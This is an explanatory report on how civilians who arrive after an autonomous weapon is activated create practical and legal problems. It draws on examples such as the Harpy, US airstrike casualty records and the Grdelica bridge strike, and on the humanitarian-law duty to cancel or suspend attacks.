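# Civilians who enter the engagement area after an autonomous weapon is activated

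## What can change between activation and strike

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. A person activates it by, for example, launching a munition, switching a ship's gun to automatic or laying a mine. The weapon then uses a target profile, rather than a person's choice, to select what to strike. The profile is a general description of what the sensors must detect, such as a shape, a heat signature or a type of radar signal. Anything that matches it can trigger an attack if it is inside the engagement area, which is the area where the activated weapon may search and strike.

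The person who activates the weapon judges the situation at that moment, but it may change before the weapon strikes. A bus may pull up beside the target, or the soldiers may put their hands up. International humanitarian law governs conduct in armed conflict, including whom and what fighters may attack. Under this law, whether a target is lawful depends on the circumstances at the time, so the delay is a legal problem as well as a practical one.

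Governments and lawyers largely agree on the core definition of an autonomous weapon. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, compares the wordings of the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the chair of the expert group that debates these weapons at the UN in Geneva. All three describe a weapon that can "select" and "engage" (attack) a target without human intervention, and the chair's text of June 2026 adds "identify". A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* includes technically crude devices as well as sophisticated ones, because its test is whether sensor input triggers the use of force.

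### From activation to impact

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that destroys air-defence radars by crashing into them, is the simplest example of this sequence. According to Sari, who draws on the manufacturer's description, the operators define a loitering area before launch and load a library of signals that known hostile radars emit. The Harpy flies to the area, circles over it and compares each signal it detects with the library. When a signal matches, the Harpy dives at the source. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy automatically aborts the attack. No person confirms the match, and the operators can launch without knowing where a radar is.

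After activation, the weapon searches for a target, finds a match, and strikes. The danger area is the smaller area around a strike in which that strike may kill or injure people. The last look is the last observation of the danger area that can still influence the decision to strike. The last abort point is the latest moment at which a person or a mechanism can still stop or divert the strike. The last look may come before the last abort point. If it comes ten seconds earlier, the strike can still be stopped during those ten seconds, but no new observation of the danger area can give anyone a reason to stop it.

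A seeker that measures only radar emissions cannot detect people standing next to the antenna. Unless another sensor covers the area, the latest information about who is near the radar is what the planners had before launch, which may be long before the weapon dives. This matters for the legal duty to suspend an attack (hold it, with the option of resuming) or cancel it (end it), because a person or system must first detect a reason to do so.

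With a more complicated design, time also passes between selecting a target and hitting it. Sari builds a hypothetical case on the SPICE-250, an Israeli precision-guided munition that runs automatic target recognition on its camera images. In standard use the pilot assigns a target to each weapon, but Sari imagines operators sending it to search for mobile air-defence systems and artillery pieces whose positions they do not know. A Harpy strikes on confirmation. This weapon would have to detect candidates, classify them, rank them if there were several, and keep tracking the right one until impact. It would also match on learned visual features, which are a proxy for what makes an object a lawful target, whereas a hostile radar signal is close to being what makes it one.

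### Guided weapons and mines

People can also walk into the danger area while a guided missile is in the air. A cruise missile flies to coordinates fixed in advance, and an anti-radiation missile such as the American HARM, when fired at one particular radar, uses its seeker to improve its aim at that radar. In both cases, the attacker knows which spot to watch and roughly when the missile will get there. An autonomous weapon has no particular target at activation, so the user cannot check at that point whether anybody is near the target. The ICRC argues that users must instead assess every strike that might happen, across the whole area and period of operation.

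The same hardware can count as an autonomous weapon or not, depending on how it is used. *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026), a Hungarian report by Qubit relaying the Guardian, describes "last-mile" drones in the Russia-Ukraine war, on which AI takes over for the final approach. If a person picked the target, such a drone falls outside the ICRC's definition, which excludes weapons that only lock on to something pre-defined. Sari notes that a homing missile starts to become an autonomous weapon once its operator widens the release settings so that the seeker may attack any member of a target class within a search area.

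Mines sit at the other end, and here the sources disagree. The ICRC calls mines that their victims set off rudimentary autonomous weapons. Sari leaves them out, because a mine reacts passively to whatever touches or approaches it and makes no choice between candidates, and he reports that the Geneva expert group has treated an existing protocol on mines as sufficient. For the present question I would side with the ICRC's grouping

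Landmines pose the same timing problem as autonomous weapons, because a person acts first and the force comes later. Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's arms and conduct of hostilities unit, told AFP in *Robots tueurs* (2026) that whoever lays a mine cannot know whether a fighter or a civilian will set it off.

### Four kinds of change

**Civilians enter the danger area of a lawful target.** Suppose a military radar stands beside an empty road when the operators launch the weapon. Forty minutes later, a bus breaks down next to it. The radar is still a lawful target and its signal still matches the target profile, but the strike would now be expected to harm a busload of people instead of no one. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The passengers are transient civilians, meaning people who pass through or arrive at a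 place and were not there when the attackers planned the strike. A weapon could carry a separate sensor to look for them, but the sensor could fail to report a person who is present (a missed detection) or report a person when no one is there (a false alarm).

**A civilian person or vehicle matches the profile.** The ICRC gives the example of a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over. Civilians fleeing the fighting drive into the engagement area in trucks of a similar shape. A sharper sensor might not help at all, because the profile fits both groups' trucks and the weapon could still strike even if the sensor detected the shape perfectly. Profiles of purely military objects are less likely to match civilians. The ICRC thinks a merchant ship is much less likely to trigger a weapon tuned to the sonar signature, shape and movement of a particular type of enemy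 submarine.

**The target loses its status.** A soldier who surrenders, is captured, or is left defenceless by wounds or sickness is hors de combat (out of the fight) and protected from attack. This change can happen within seconds. The ICRC describes one soldier laying down a weapon and raising his hands, and another preparing to shoulder a weapon and fire. The two movements could look alike in sensor data. Objects change status as well. A civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry troops to the front is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way. When the owner gets it back, it still has the same shape and engine heat. Sari cites a similar case from the British military manual, in which a headquarters stops being a military objective once the formation deploys elsewhere.

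The wider situation can change after a weapon is activated. A ceasefire may take effect while a munition launched earlier is still circling. Or an army may want to destroy a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and the enemy then turns back. The reason for attacking the bridge is gone, even though the bridge itself is the same. The ICRC notes that the military advantage of destroying identical objects varies as the wider context changes, and that an object whose destruction no longer offers a definite advantage is not a military objective. A camera pointed at the bridge won't show this change, so the information has to reach the weapon, or somebody who can stop it, from outside.

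The Harpy aborts automatically only when the radar goes silent, because it then has no signal to follow. A silent radar generally remains a lawful target, so the abort reflects the limits of the seeker and gives civilians no particular protection. The bus beside the road and the noon ceasefire would not trigger it, because neither changes the radar's signal.

### How long the interval lasts

A ship's close-in defence gun works in seconds. The American Phalanx, in service since 1980, searches, evaluates threats, tracks and fires without operator input during the engagement, because a missile flying at 300 metres a second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds. Gisel told AFP that crews supervise such systems but do not approve each strike.

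The gun fires within seconds of detecting a target, but the crew may have switched it to automatic hours earlier, and on the ICRC's reading an attack begins at activation. In Gisel's account, the setting limits the risk to civilians: the gun is used on the high seas against incoming missiles with an identifiable signature. The short engagement helps, but a gun left on automatic near a busy airport would endanger civilians more, even with the same reaction time.

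Loitering munitions extend the time between activation and strike from minutes to hours. Sari cites a Brookings Institution article, according to which the Harpy can search for 2.5 hours after launch and has a range of more than 300 miles, while the HARM has only a short flight. During a search that long, a road that was empty at launch can fill with traffic. A mine stays active far longer, until something sets it off or its self-destruct mechanism, if it has one, destroys it. It can still be active after the war has ended.

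According to the ICRC, the likelihood and scale of relevant changes grow with the size of the area, the length of the operation and how fast the situation moves, and the risk is greatest in or near cities and other populated places. A time limit alone therefore doesn't account for the difference between two hours over open water and two hours over a market town.

### Present practice, and where it is heading

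According to the ICRC, current use of autonomous weapons is fairly restrained. Militaries typically direct them only at things that are military by nature, such as missiles, radars and warships. They use most of these weapons only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers or similar measures. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all operate under the supervision of a person who can intervene before a strike. Mines are the major exception. Armies have used them much more loosely, and the results were bad enough to lead to treaties against them.

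Limiting autonomous weapons to targets such as warships and fencing off the danger area each address part of the problem. A warship does not become a civilian object at a certain time of day, and a fence keeps out civilians who are passing through. Both practices also count towards feasible precautions, the steps to spare civilians that are practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

Sari independently describes the same pattern as the ICRC, with military targets and civilians mostly absent. But the ICRC publishes no count to support "majority" or "almost all", and for supervised defensive systems it cites a working paper from 2015. It also uses present practice to argue that its proposed restrictions would place little burden on armies, so it has some reason to emphasize how restrained that practice is. Its account is probably broadly right for ship guns and the active protection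 systems that shoot down projectiles aimed at vehicles. It is less reliable for loitering munitions, which search for targets.

The ICRC sees these limits eroding. It cites the rapid integration of AI into targeting, the development of swarms, greater autonomy in weapons generally, and a wider range of targets and situations of use, as with "offensive" loitering munitions. An earlier speech by its president, *We must adopt a human-centered approach*, described the trend as a wider range of targets, longer periods of use and fewer possibilities for humans to intervene, all of which bear directly on the interval between activation and strike. Gisel now worries about a munition that finds a radar on infrastructure that civilians also use. In November 2026, A News reported, the ICRC said the risks had intensified throughout the year, and states meeting in Geneva that month gave their experts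 two more years to work on rules.

It is harder to establish whether armies have already used such weapons against people. The Associated Press, in *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026), wrote in August that the UN and the Red Cross had not confirmed battlefield use of autonomous weapons. That seems to conflict with the ICRC's own statement that armed forces already use them, unless the news agency meant only the newer kind. Commentators most often cite Libya in March 2020, where a UN panel reported the use of Turkish-made Kargu-2 loitering munitions against retreating forces and credited them with a "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari cautions that the panel's account does not establish that the munitions developed and validated targets entirely on board. The panel's phrase describes a weapon that its users launch and then leave to find its targets. Retreating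 soldiers are still lawful targets, but some of them will be wounded and some may be trying to surrender.

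## How often civilians arrive after the decision to strike

The best evidence on late arrivals comes from strikes that people directed, above all American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. An aircrew or a distant operator chose the target, usually watched it on video, and released a weapon that landed moments later, but civilians still walked into the blast. An autonomous weapon may strike hours after it is activated, so figures from these airstrikes do not apply to it directly, but they give some idea of how often people arrive at a place that someone has just judged to be clear.

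### What a collateral damage estimate leaves out

Before a strike, American analysts estimate the likely harm to civilians by following the Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to all US combatant commands. Each munition has a "collateral effects radius", the distance within which the danger to bystanders or buildings exceeds a set limit. In the first three of five levels of analysis, that limit is a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds to an unprotected person standing in the open. The analysts draw the radius around the target and look for civilian structures inside it. If they find none, they call the estimate "low" and stop. Otherwise, they go up a level and consider a way of reducing the effects, such as a bomb that buries itself before it explodes. They estimate the number of casualties only at the fifth level, using tables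 of population density.

This can work for a family at home, because the house is on the map, but not for the same family on the road. The Joint Staff concedes that the method "does not account for unknown transient civilian or noncombatant personnel", and gives cars passing on roads and people walking down the street as examples. The method also excludes anyone whose presence planners cannot predict "to reasonable certainty". The standard casualty estimate leaves out people using a canal, because they are mobile, and the commander has to judge how many may be there. An estimate of zero therefore means that the analysts expect no harm to the people they know about, but others may still be in the street.

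The Joint Staff recommends "pattern of life" analysis to account for passers-by. Analysts watch a place long enough to learn when civilians gather there, so that the attackers can strike at another time. The Joint Staff also asks for a wider margin when the target is moving, since nobody knows exactly where it will be when the weapon goes off. Analysts have to warn the commander of added risk if they have no imagery less than 90 days old. That limit may be reasonable for locating a house, but it doesn't help analysts predict where a pedestrian will be.

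### What the Pentagon's casualty files contain

Khan (2021), in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes*, analysed the US military's internal assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. Her newspaper, the New York Times, obtained 1,311 of at least 2,866 such assessments through Freedom of Information requests and lawsuits. The military had judged 216 of the 1,311 credible, meaning that the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. The newspaper visited the sites of 60 credible cases and in 35 found the exact point of impact, survivors and witnesses.

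In more than half of the 216 cases, someone entered the camera's view of the target between the weapon's firing and its impact. These arrivals made up only 10 per cent of the casualties the military acknowledged, because such a strike typically killed one or two people, while other causes harmed more people at once. The shares overlap because a case can have several causes.

| Cause | Share of credible cases in the files | Share of acknowledged casualties | At the sites the newspaper visited |
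|---|---|---|---|
| Someone entered after firing | More than half | 10% | No figure |
| Failure to detect civilians | About a fifth | Slightly under a fifth | 37% of cases, nearly three-quarters of casualties |
| Misidentification | 4% | No figure | 17% of cases, nearly a third of casualties |
| Secondary explosions | No figure | Nearly a third | Half of casualties |

"More than half" refers only to strikes known to have harmed civilians, which are a minority of all strikes. PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS* reported a total of 31,406 US airstrikes in Iraq and Syria, when the US had admitted 1,139 civilian deaths. Dividing the 109 or more late-arrival cases by that total gives roughly one strike in 300, though the two counts do not cover exactly the same strikes. The true rate was probably higher, because the newspaper had fewer than half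 of the assessments and the military had dismissed many allegations after little investigation.

The rate also omits cases in which civilians arrived but were not hurt. In March 2017, operators attacking a mortar tube in Mosul twice called off a strike because civilians had entered the frame. They eventually fired, and shrapnel killed a man pushing a cart down the road. Civilians arrived at least three times during this attack, but only one case appears in the casualty files.

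### Who counts as a late arrival

The military can notice late arrivals unusually easily because the camera is already pointing at the target and records anyone who walks in. A family under a roof may never appear on the video. *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024), a study of the same files, calls late arrivals the kind of casualty that the military is "most apt to identify independently". "More than half" is therefore probably too high as a share of all the strikes that harmed civilians. The site visits also suggest this, since undetected and misidentified civilians make up a much larger share of the cases there than in the files.

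The camera also misses some arrivals. In June 2016, during Ramadan, a strike on an Islamic State fighter on a motorcycle near Mosul University killed five civilians and wounded four. One of the dead was at a fruit stand under a tarpaulin, and another was under the awning of an ice cream shop. The military reported injuries to only two people, both of whom appeared in the footage before the strike. Anyone who walked under the tarpaulin after the last check of the footage would also have been hidden from the camera.

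Another problem with the definition is that the files count anyone who comes into the picture as an arrival, even though that person may have been standing just outside it all along. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) uses the phrase "transient civilian presence" for the children in the 2021 Kabul drone strike, whom the military missed because they were outside the frame of the video. A wider view would catch people just outside the frame, but it would help less with somebody who drives in from two kilometres away.

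Analysts have also made the opposite mistake and treated residents as passers-by. In March 2016 they saw ten children playing near a suspected chemical weapons site in West Mosul and classed them as transient, reasoning that a night strike would spare them. One participant in the review disagreed and thought the children lived in or near the compound, based on local customs about where children may play. The strike went ahead. The military later accepted as credible the allegation that ten children had died, and the newspaper found that the strike had killed 21 members of one family.

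In February 2017, a strike on a "high value individual" at a funeral in Mosul hit two civilians (injured according to Khan's article, killed according to the later paper). The military's reviewers concluded that nobody could have predicted their presence "to reasonable certainty", the phrase the Joint Staff uses to exclude passers-by from the estimate. But funerals attract people, and the reviewers themselves recommended an additional aircraft to watch the wider scene, because both aircraft on hand had zoomed in on the target. Khan argues that wider views and more drones could have averted many of these deaths, which officials often describe as unavoidable accidents. The reviewers' recommendation supports her argument, although drones were scarce throughout the battles for Mosul and Raqqa.

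### How much goes unreported

All of these shares rest on an incomplete count. *From Aspiration to Action* (2024), by CNA, an American research organisation that studies civilian harm for the Pentagon, gives two estimates of how many civilians the US-led coalition killed in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2019. The coalition's own estimate is about 1,300, while the monitoring group Airwars puts the toll at 8,000 to 13,000. Khan's account of the military's investigations helps explain the gap. Across 1,311 assessments, investigators visited the strike site in one case and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. The forms had no specific boxes for the factors behind an error, and the few fields for causes or lessons learned are mostly empty or redacted. Anyone counting causes therefore has to infer most of them from the written narratives.

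Because of this gap, the true share of late arrivals could be quite different from 10 per cent. Ten per cent of 1,300 deaths is 130, treating casualties as deaths for simplicity. If the military noticed nearly every late arrival and missed mainly other victims, those 130 people are only 1 to 2 per cent of the Airwars total. If it missed late arrivals as often as everybody else, the share stays at 10 per cent. The share would be higher if many of the missing dead had walked in outside the frame. The available data are not enough to tell which of these is right.

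Larry Lewis, who led the Pentagon's efforts to prevent civilian casualties before moving to CNA, has spent years studying what causes them. The approach is to reconstruct individual incidents, identify the factors behind each one and then aggregate them (CNA 2014). According to CNA's *Larry Lewis* page, in 2018 he named two main mechanisms, the presence of civilians near a valid target and misidentification. The first includes both civilians who arrive after the decision to strike and residents whom nobody noticed.

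Lewis told Khan that the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut almost all of his aggregate analysis from their 2018 study, which relied mainly on interviews with the officers who assess casualties. Those officers could identify secondary explosions and people entering the frame, which reviewers of strike video are best placed to see. In a footnote in its 2015 instruction, the Joint Staff attributed most collateral damage incidents to misidentification, but that cause appears in 4 per cent of the files.

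A newer and larger study, *Preparing for Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response in Large-Scale Combat Operations* (Lewis, Verleysen and colleagues, 2024), drew on more than 2,000 cases from two decades. It identified four types of failure, listed by CNA (2024): breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian environment, cognitive bias and false assumptions, and not exploring ways to reduce harm. A case in which someone walks in at the last moment could fall under any of the four, so the categories still don't show how often civilians arrive after the decision to strike.

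The record also comes from counter-insurgency wars. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* cautions that American procedures for limiting civilian harm derive mainly from such wars, and that many would be unworkable against an enemy of similar strength. Against such an enemy, there would probably be fewer cameras over each target, so crews would see fewer of the people who arrive and investigators would have less footage for counting them.

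### The train on the Grdelica bridge

In April 1999, NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia and hit a passenger train, killing at least 10 people and injuring at least 15. A committee reporting to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, reconstructed the attack second by second from material NATO supplied, including cockpit video, and from a critical technical study by Ekkehard Wenz.

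The person guiding the first bomb was many miles away, watching the aim point on a screen of about five inches. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, said the person saw a flash of movement less than a second before impact and could no longer divert the bomb, which cut the second coach in half.

Wenz argued that the crew had much longer to react. Amnesty International's *NATO Intervention in Yugoslavia, “Collateral Damage” or Unlawful Killings?* cites a German newspaper's report that NATO had shown the video to the press at three times its real speed, which made the train seem extremely fast. NATO's spokesman said analysts sped up the tapes to get through them all. The committee concluded that even on Wenz's figures the crew probably had less than 7 or 8 seconds to react, and that the train came into view only while the bomb was in flight, so the people on the train were late arrivals on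 either account.

A wider view of the line could have helped more than a faster reaction. A train travelling at 70 km/h, a plausible speed, covers about 155 metres in eight seconds. A camera that showed the track up to a kilometre away would have given about 50 seconds' notice.

When the crew released the second bomb, they already knew that they had hit a train. They aimed at the other end of the bridge, but smoke and cloud hid it, and they did not know that the train had slid forward into the bomb's path. The committee was divided on whether the second attack involved recklessness, but agreed to recommend no investigation of the incident.

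### An illustration: how quickly a look goes out of date

A simple model shows how long a look at the danger area remains useful. The densities in it are invented. Suppose that people cross open country independently, in straight lines and in random directions. The number who enter an area per hour is then

ρvP/π

where ρ is the number of moving people per square kilometre, v is their speed and P is the perimeter of the area. If everyone walked straight at the boundary, ρvP people would cross it each hour. In fact half of them are heading away from any given stretch of it and most of the others approach at an angle. Averaging over all directions divides the figure by π.

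For a circle of radius r, the formula becomes 2ρvr. If the danger radius is 100 metres and people walk at 5 km/h, then in an hour a walker comes within 100 metres of everything in a strip 5 kilometres long and 200 metres wide, which is one square kilometre. With 0.2 moving people per square kilometre, 0.2 people enter the danger area per hour, or one every five hours.

Over two hours the expected number of arrivals is 0.4, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. The chance that somebody is inside at any one moment is about 0.6 per cent (0.2 people per square kilometre times an area of 0.0314 square kilometres). This is much lower because the average path through the circle is 157 metres long and takes just under two minutes.

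The relevant figure is 0.6 per cent for a munition that strikes once, at a moment unrelated to the walkers' movements. The 33 per cent figure is the chance that a sensor watching the same spot for two hours would detect somebody. It is also closer to the kind of figure needed for a mine, which a person sets off by arriving, although a mine's trigger covers a far smaller area.

Now suppose that an observer sees the circle empty. The chance that somebody is inside drops to zero and then climbs back as people walk in:

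| Time since the circle was seen empty | Chance someone is inside, 0.2 people per km² | Chance someone is inside, 200 people per km² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.06% | 43% |
| 30 seconds | 0.17% | 81% |
| 1 minute | 0.32% | 96% |
| 2 minutes | 0.58% | 99.7% |
| 2 minutes 24 seconds or more | 0.63% | 99.8% |

At the lower density, the look loses half its value as evidence in about a minute and the rest by 2 minutes 24 seconds, the time it takes to walk the full 200 metres across the circle. After that, the observer knows no more about walkers in the circle than somebody who knew only how many people usually cross the district. In the earlier example of the radar beside an empty road, a look forty minutes old would provide no evidence about passers-by.

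In the model, waiting longer adds no risk after those first minutes, so a weapon that strikes after two hours is no more likely to hit a walker than one that strikes after three minutes. Long searches are more dangerous in practice because the number of people in the district can change, while the model holds it fixed.

With 200 moving people per square kilometre, someone enters the circle every 18 seconds, and about six people are inside on average. The circle would be empty in about one look out of 500. Planners can therefore tell without a final look that a strike there will probably catch someone.

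A recent look helps most between these extremes. With 5 people per square kilometre, the background chance of finding someone inside is about 15 per cent, and a look that is ten seconds old cuts it to 1.4 per cent.

The faster people are moving, the sooner an observation goes out of date. Cars at 50 km/h cross the circle in about 14 seconds. To see everyone who could arrive during a 30-second flight, an observer has to watch an extra 42 metres in every direction for walkers, which doubles the area under observation, and an extra 417 metres for cars, which makes it 27 times as large. An observer who zooms in on the target, as the crews did at the Mosul funeral, therefore loses most of the warning that a car is approaching.

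### Where real movement breaks the model

People travel along roads, and an average density per square kilometre does not reflect this. Suppose a road with 60 cars an hour runs through the middle of the danger area. At 50 km/h, each car spends about 14 seconds inside, so the chance that at least one car is there at a given moment is 21 per cent. The chance of finding one in a nearby field may be close to zero.

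Short scans of such a road are misleading. Khan found that analysts sometimes relied on scans as brief as 11 seconds to conclude that no civilians were in the area. On this imaginary road, an 11-second scan would show no cars about two times in three. Watching for longer gives planners a better estimate of the traffic, but they still can't know whether a car will be there at the moment of impact.

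Civilians who stop in an area raise the chance that somebody is inside, because the average number of people there equals the arrival rate multiplied by the length of stay. If each of the rare walkers in the illustration stayed for an hour instead of two minutes, the chance of finding somebody inside would rise from 0.6 to 18 per cent, with no change in the number of arrivals. Markets, checkpoints and broken-down buses all make people stay longer. Where people stay put, an observation of the area also remains useful for longer, provided that the observer can see them.

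Civilians also travel in groups. The model counts forty people on one bus as forty separate arrivals, but they arrive together. This grouping makes a given strike less likely to harm anyone, but makes the harm much worse when it occurs.

Daily routines also change who is in a building. In the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar, about 200 villagers walked every night for a month to four houses on the outer edge to get away from the fighting. American forces struck the houses shortly before 3 a.m. in July 2016, believing the buildings were Islamic State staging areas, and killed more than 120 people by the newspaper's count. Even a recent daytime look at the houses would have been poor evidence of who was in them at night.

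Fighting displaces people, often towards the places that armies attack. In February 2017, a family fleeing West Mosul on Islamic State orders stopped at an intersection where other fleeing residents had gathered, and an airstrike aimed at a supposed car bomb killed seven people there. In Hawija, displaced families who could not afford rent had begun squatting in an industrial zone shortly before a strike on a car-bomb factory in June 2015. The planners had reduced their estimate of civilian deaths to zero, but as many as 70 people died. A first strike can also draw people in. Khan describes cases in which people hurried to a bombing site to help and the military mistook them for fighters. The chance that civilians are present can therefore be highest just after an attack, when a second weapon may already be on its way.

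## The legal duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies when civilians appear after an attack has begun. It says an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the attack may be expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Governments accept that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Lawyers disagree about what this duty requires of someone who activates a weapon without knowing what it will strike, and much of the disagreement is about when the attack begins.

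### Who must act, and on what knowledge

The treaty states this duty in the passive voice, without specifying who must cancel, whereas the neighbouring rule on verifying targets applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to Sari, Switzerland and Austria argued at the negotiating conference that only the higher levels of command could realistically meet such obligations. Most states now take a broader view. Under the British military manual, the obligations extend even to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, provided he has some discretion over how to carry out the attack. The narrow view seems hard to apply to cancellation, because the senior commander who approved a strike is rarely the person watching when civilians arrive.

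The drafting history also favours the broad view. A 1973 commentary on the draft gave separate duties to the people who launch an attack, because the planners' observations might have been partly wrong and circumstances might have changed since. Under the British test, an operator has discretion only until launch, unless there is an abort button, in which case the discretion lasts as long as the button works.

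A reason to cancel or suspend must also "become apparent" to somebody, and the treaty doesn't specify whether this includes facts the attacker would have learned by looking. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that people who plan, decide on or execute attacks have to rely on the information reasonably available to them at the time. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026) takes a similar standard from the "Rendulic Rule", which emerged from the Hostages Case, a war crimes trial. Both standards cover the execution of the attack, so information that arrives after launch counts. "Reasonably available" also covers more than what a person happens to notice. If a patrol has radioed that teachers are leading pupils down the road, an officer who left the message unread would struggle to argue that nothing was apparent.

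States differ on how much doubt about a target should stop an attack. Sari reports that Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, attackers should seek more information even when the doubt is slight, a standard that many lawyers reject as unrealistic. A crew attacking a building might receive a report that the enemy troops inside have left, and think it 40 per cent likely to be true. The 60 per cent chance that the troops are still there would meet Norway's standard but probably not that of France and Spain. These standards concern the target's status and don't specify how sure a crew must be that civilians are near it.

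### Feasible efforts and excessive harm

The ICRC describes the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, although the treaty's "shall" sounds absolute. Feasibility depends on humanitarian considerations and on military considerations such as the danger to troops who would have to gather more information and competing demands for scarce surveillance aircraft. Sari describes the related duty to verify targets as an obligation of conduct, which means that attackers must make the effort but don't have to guarantee the result.

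The two bombs at the Grdelica bridge show how the duty to cancel an attack depends on feasibility. According to General Clark, nobody could have diverted the first bomb in time. The duty applies much more strongly to the second bomb, because the crew already knew they had hit a train.

The arrival of civilians does not by itself make an attack unlawful. Wood gives the example of an enemy command centre in a city, where between five and ten civilians usually work alongside the military staff. He supposes that the centre is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. An attacker who sees eight cleaners and secretaries inside then has no duty to cancel on grounds of excessive harm. But if, to extend the example, thirty visitors enter the building after the attacker releases a bomb that will destroy it, the expected deaths rise to between thirty-five and forty, well above the limit,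 and the attacker must divert the bomb if that is feasible. Real commanders have no such figure, because the law does not specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, so two reasonable officers might disagree about whether to stop.

Attackers must take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, even when too few civilians have arrived for the harm to be excessive. If a munition can circle for another ten minutes without losing its target and two passers-by will be gone by then, the attacker may have to wait.

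### States that have not joined the Protocol

A customary rule binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, so it can bind a state that never joined the treaty. The ICRC lists the duty to cancel or suspend an attack as Rule 19 in its study of customary humanitarian law. The study is not binding, but other lawyers draw on it. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) does so, and notes that the United States is not a party to the Protocol but that most of the Protocol's rules on conducting hostilities reflect customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher both taught at the US Naval War College and wrote in a personal capacity, and their article opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, so their agreement with the ICRC on this point carries some weight.

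Israel, where the Harpy is made, is also not a party to the Protocol, but its Supreme Court has insisted on a similar precaution. Sari notes that in the 2006 Targeted Killings case, the court required "most thoroughly verified" information about the identity and activity of a civilian said to be taking part in the fighting.

For these states, the argument is mostly about what the duty means in practice. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026), published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that many disagreements over how the law applies to lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) grew out of older disputes. Autonomous weapons make those disputes more important. Soldiers usually didn't need an exact definition of when an attack starts if a person aimed at a known target and fired, but when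 a weapon searches for two hours, the definition can determine which facts are legally relevant.

### When does the attack begin?

The Protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or defence. For a weapon that can strike several times, this definition does not settle whether the whole operation is one attack or each strike is a separate attack. It also leaves open whether the attack begins when a person activates the weapon or only when the weapon selects a target.

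Wood argues that the person who deploys the weapon carries out the attack, because an act of violence needs an actor and a machine isn't one. On his account, the weapon only executes a process, much as a shell follows the path set by the gun crew. The legal question is therefore whether the person made a reasonable choice, given what the weapon was likely to do in that place. Civilians who arrive after activation matter to that question because a careful person would have allowed for them.

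Calling deployment "the attack" keeps responsibility with people and fits the way the law already treats artillery. If a civilian steps into the path of a shell, nobody argues that the shell has broken the law. But a shell lands within seconds or minutes and the crew can't recall it, while a loitering munition may search for hours and accept an abort command throughout. The duty to cancel assumes that an attack can continue after launch, so treating deployment as the attack doesn't remove the duty to respond to what happens next. Wood concentrates on the choice to deploy and doesn't discuss cancellation in the body of the article, but his argument doesn't rule it out, since he accepts that information available during execution counts.

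The ICRC treats each strike as a separate attack that must be lawful, but considers all of them to begin when the weapon is activated. It reasons that people must make the legal assessments and, with these weapons, can only do so before activation. It also points to a treaty on landmines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a mine is laid.

The ICRC wants users to assess every possible strike in advance, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. It thinks they can do this only under tight limits on the targets, area and duration. The reasoning is sound in principle, because if every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, the one it makes will be too. An attacker might be able to make this assessment for a weapon that targets submarines in an empty stretch of sea, but in a town there are too many possible strikes to check.

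An attack that starts before it has a target is an odd idea. If the weapon searches for two hours and finds nothing, then on the ICRC's definition no attack ever took place. The user couldn't know at activation whether any attacks had begun, or how many. But the early start has a practical benefit, because the duty to cancel then covers the whole search. A user who learns that families are moving into the area can't wait for the weapon to choose a target before deciding whether to call off the attack.

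**Sari** objects that activation is the wrong moment for most of these duties. He starts from the related rule that attackers must verify "the objectives to be attacked". Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry. A person or a machine has to check the actual object, and at activation there is no specific object to check. Proportionality can't be assessed then either, because nobody can estimate who will die beside a target without knowing where it is.

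International case law gives him some support. In *Dragomir Milošević*, a case on the siege of Sarajevo, the defence tried to justify attacks by the character of the zones where they took place. The appeal judges rejected this and required case-by-case assessment. An engagement area is also a zone, and a user can assess it without having assessed what the weapon finds there.

Sari then argues against the ICRC that if only people may make these assessments, and they can't make them before the weapon has chosen a target, no autonomous weapon could comply with the law. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC and most states don't. Sari would instead drop the claim that only people may make the assessments. He argues that nothing in the verification rule stops planners, who remain bound by the law, from using a machine to carry out part of their duty, as long as the machine does the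 job well enough.

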